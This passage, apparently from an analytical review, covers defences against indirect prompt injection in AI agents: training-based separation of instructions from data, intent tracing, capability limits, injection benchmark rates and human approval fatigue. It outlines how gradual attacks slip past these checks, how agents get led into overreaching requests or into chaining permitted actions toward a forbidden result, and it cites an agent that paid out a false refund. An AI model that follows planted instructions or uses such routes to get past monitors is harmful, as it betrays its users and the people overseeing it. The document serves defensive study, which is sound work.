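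The check's false alarms are a serious drawback. If each harmless thought independently has a 16% chance of setting it off, a task with five such thoughts has a 58% chance of at least one interruption. Real agents may set it off more or less often than GPT-4o's invented thoughts did. The attacks were also fixed texts, so the results don't show how well the check would work against an attacker who knew about it and wrote the planted text to make the agent's plan sound innocent.

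### Training a model to rank its sources

Nakash and colleagues suggest borrowing the next defence from databases, where programmers faced a similar problem called SQL injection. A customer could type a command into a form's name field, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending their own command separately from the customer's text, so that nothing in the text could become part of the command. Human psychology offers no model for this defence, because people seldom need training to know who is speaking to them.

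A language model processes everything as one sequence, so developers can only train it to behave as if instructions and data were separate. StruQ, a method from 2024, reserves special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins. A filter removes any copies of those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. The developer then trains the model on examples, some with an extra instruction planted in the data, in which the correct answer always responds only to the real instruction.

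SecAlign uses similar examples but gives the model two answers to each. One answer, y₊, does what the user asked, and the other, y₋, does what the planted text asked. If x is the whole input, training increases the difference

log p(y₊ | x) − log p(y₋ | x)

relative to its value before training. The model therefore learns to make the attacker's answer less likely as well as to make the user's answer more likely.

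An instruction hierarchy extends the ranking to more than two sources. Developers usually put their own instructions first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. They train the model on conflicts between these levels so that it learns to ignore the lower-ranked instruction.

All three methods teach the model a tendency by example, so a gradual attack may get past them. A model that has learned to ignore abrupt commands may not recognise a command at the end of a long invented conversation. SecAlign, for instance, stopped nearly all the abrupt attacks on Llama 3.1 8B but few of the conversational ones. Adding such conversations to the training examples should help, though an attacker can then look for something else the examples leave out.

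Automated attackers can help keep the examples up to date. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses before a wider release through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve by competing. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI can train its models against any gradual approaches this attacker finds, but it may not find any.

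### Tracing an instruction back to its source

Another defence lets the model read planted instructions but checks whether it intends to follow them. IntentGuard, presented in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), makes a reasoning model list the instructions it plans to follow. A separate step compares each one with the text in the context window to find its source. If an instruction came from an untrusted source, the system either warns the user or hides the passage containing it and runs the model again.

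IntentGuard treats every instruction from an untrusted source as malicious, so it should flag a request to work out a sum, planted in a bug report, just as it would flag a request for credentials. Starting with a harmless request could therefore put the attacker at a disadvantage, because it gives the defence an extra chance to detect the attack. A gradual change of subject that contains no request doesn't carry the same risk.

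Kang and colleagues tested the system against attacks that another program repeatedly rewrote to defeat it. On a benchmark of web tasks, the system reduced these attacks' success rate from 100% to 8.5% on Qwen3-32B and from 72.6% to 10.9% on gpt-oss-20B. The remaining successes matter because the method relies on the model's own list, and an attacker can try to keep an instruction off that list.

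Some tasks also require an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as completing the to-do items in an email. Kang and colleagues say that the user should mark such material as trusted. This works poorly against an attack like the one by Xu and colleagues, where a website gives several steps of real help before the harmful one. The agent can't use the help without following the site's instructions, and a user who marks the whole site as trusted also marks the harmful step as trusted.

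### Limiting what the agent can do

The defences so far are meant to stop a model from trying to carry out a planted instruction. System designers can instead assume that the model will sometimes try, and block the action. For example, an agent that has read a public bug report might still be able to edit the website's code and run tests, but not open the password store or send email.

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a short program of tool calls. The second processes the untrusted text and extracts values such as a date or an address, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each call against rules that depend on where its values came from. A web page can therefore supply a wrong date, but it can't add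 a step to the program.

The reason this doesn't depend on how gradual the text is can be written as a product:

attack success rate = share of trials in which the agent attempts the action × share of those attempts that the system allows

A harmless lead-in can make the agent more likely to attempt the attacker's action, but it can't make the rules more likely to allow it. If the rules forbid the action, the attack's success rate is zero, whether the lead-in persuades the agent 9% of the time or 90%. The rules don't depend on the attacker's text, so its tone and order can't change them. This holds only if the software enforces the rules correctly and the text can't influence which rules apply.

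The limits don't help when the attacker's goal lies within what the agent is allowed to do. Kang and colleagues point out that such limits offer little protection against false information or a phishing link in an email summary, because the agent is still only writing a summary. Likewise, the agent that paid out a false refund in Liu and colleagues' collection misused a power it needed for its job. Kang and colleagues add that strict limits can make an agent less useful.

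Harm can also build up gradually through the agent's actions. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records, save files to a shared folder and change who can open the folder. Each action can be legitimate on its own, but together they can make the records public. A rule that checks one action at a time would miss this. The system needs to track what the agent has read and stop it from making a folder public once the folder contains private data.

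Commercial agents often combine learned checks on what the agent reads with learned checks on what it does. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that examine tool outputs for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently. The classifier judges the action itself, which a gradual lead-in may not disguise, but it can misjudge an action in ways a fixed rule wouldn't.

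### Cleaning only the first tool output

Rashidi proposes a defence that takes less work, which is to remove planted instructions from only the first tool output. The work would stay the same however many tools the agent used. In his tests on GPT-4o-mini, 12 of the 18 successful attacks had the instruction in the first output, so cleaning it would have prevented 67% of them.

That number is calculated from where the successes occurred, on the assumption that the cleaning never misses anything. With only 18 successes, the true share could plausibly lie between 44% and 84%. The number also depends on the experiment having put the instruction in each of the five positions equally often, whereas an attacker who knew about the defence would avoid the first position.

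The experiment's 20 tasks were also short. Each needed at most three tools, so the fourth and fifth outputs weren't part of the normal work. An agent that spends an afternoon on a project may read hundreds of outputs, and the first has no special importance.

The proposal is especially unsuitable against gradual attacks. The first page in Xu and colleagues' attack contains only working advice, so there would be nothing to remove from it. Cleaning every output takes more work, but doesn't depend on where the attacker places the injection.

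### Injection rates in late 2026

Developers now report very low success rates for some standard attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card includes results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks written by participants in public competitions. The card also reports a harder test, in which an attacking program made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the program on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models.

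| Model | Benchmark, one attempt | Benchmark, 15 attempts | Coding attempts, no probes | Coding attempts, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 2.42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 0.39% |

The two tests rank the models differently. Fable 5.1 was the most resistant of the three to the competition attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. The attacker broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios, or 18 with the probes. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts in each at a 9.26% success rate would almost certainly have broken all 40. So some tasks are much easier to attack than others, which the average doesn't show.

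On the benchmark, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Anthropic's other classifiers were switched on and sent about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that this made no real difference to the success rate.

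The rates also depend on the set of attacks used. The Decoder had earlier reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. The rate was 4.8% in the later card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the model had become weaker. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but Anthropic notes that browser attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still work on more recent models without additional safeguards.

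Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. These figures can't be compared with Anthropic's because the companies used different tests. The gap between OpenAI's two figures does suggest that the model still finds instructions in outside material harder to resist than those an attacker types directly.

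None of these figures seems to separate gradual or multi-step injections from abrupt ones. The trained attacker had refined its methods against earlier models, but it doesn't necessarily lead the agent through a series of small requests within a single attempt. Some of the benchmark's attacks may well have harmless openings, since one successful group of attacks did in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, but the published rates don't show how those attacks performed.

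PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* comes closer to the conditions in which a gradual attack might work. It uses long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks modelled on real chains of events. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, though as a security company it has an interest in showing that the danger persists. But an attack on a long task isn't necessarily gradual, because a single abrupt instruction can arrive halfway through.

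A success rate near 1% on known attacks is therefore weak evidence about gradual ones. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.7% of the time on Codex with GPT-5.5 after five helpful steps, but they used a different model and a different test, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the steps add on newer models. Developers could measure this by running their existing benchmarks twice, once with the planted instruction alone and once with it after several harmless steps from the same source.

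### The person who approves the actions

Many agents ask their user for permission before doing something risky. A user might approve an agent's requests to read a file, run a test and install a package before the agent asks to send the file to an outside address. Here a person grants the small requests, so the evidence from studies of people might apply directly.

People approve agent requests they shouldn't. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who reviewed requests as they came up approved 96 of the 238 (40.3%) that went beyond what the task required. Participants who wrote a permission policy in advance still approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that their policy referred back to them. The policies had already decided some requests, and those left over may have been harder to judge, so the higher rate doesn't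 show that writing a policy makes people careless.

There is also evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop examining requests because they receive too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. For example, someone who approves an ordinary-looking installation script also approves whatever code it contains.

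These reports can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong. Most of them also don't describe a foot-in-the-door effect. A user who chooses to allow everything never faces a target request, so the earlier approvals have no later decision to influence.

Even when the prompts continue, approving an agent's action differs from granting a stranger a favour, because the user approves the agent's requests to get her own work done. Under self-perception theory, that outside reason should weaken the effect, as the $1 payment did for Burger and Caldwell's petition signers. The requests also come quickly and from the same source, which made people less compliant in Chartrand and colleagues' study. But a user who has approved 50 harmless actions may reasonably conclude that the agent is reliable, which would make her less careful without changing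 how she sees herself.

Sending a safety check's alarms to a person could make fatigue worse, as Nakash and colleagues warn. Suppose one thought in 1,000 is harmful and their check catches 97% of those, roughly its performance on GPT-4o-mini. With false alarms on 16% of harmless thoughts, only about one alarm in 166 would be real, and few people would keep reading each one carefully.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the choice of when to ask users for approval as a trade-off between fatigue and security. An "always allow" button reduces interruptions by trusting more actions. Screening that asks only about risky actions is supposed to avoid this trade-off, but the paper's May 2026 review found no commercial product that used it. Anthropic's classifier for dangerous actions, now on by default in its coding agent, seems to move toward this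 kind of screening.

The review also describes agents that ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This is particularly useful against gradual attacks if the user approves the plan before the agent reads any outside text, because the attacker then can't influence what she sees. It also replaces a long series of approvals with one. The agent must still ask her again when it finds something the plan doesn't cover, and an attacker can try to cause this.

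Better approval prompts may help people notice when harmless steps add up to something harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 volunteers make 12 approval decisions each, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces showed the same facts, but one listed the agent's earlier actions chronologically and the other organised them around their combined consequences. Comparing those two isolates the effect of how the facts are organised. The study doesn't test fatigue over a long session, since nobody made more than 12 decisions.

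No study seems to have tested whether approving harmless actions makes a person more likely to approve a harmful one. An experiment could show the same harmful request to three groups. One would see it straight away, another after approving 20 harmless requests, and the last after dismissing 20 notices that asked for no permission. Fatigue should make the second and third groups less careful, while a foot-in-the-door effect should appear only in the second. If 40% of people would approve the harmful request straight away, the average effects found in earlier human research would raise that to between 49% and 57%. Detecting the smaller increase would take nearly 500 people in each group.
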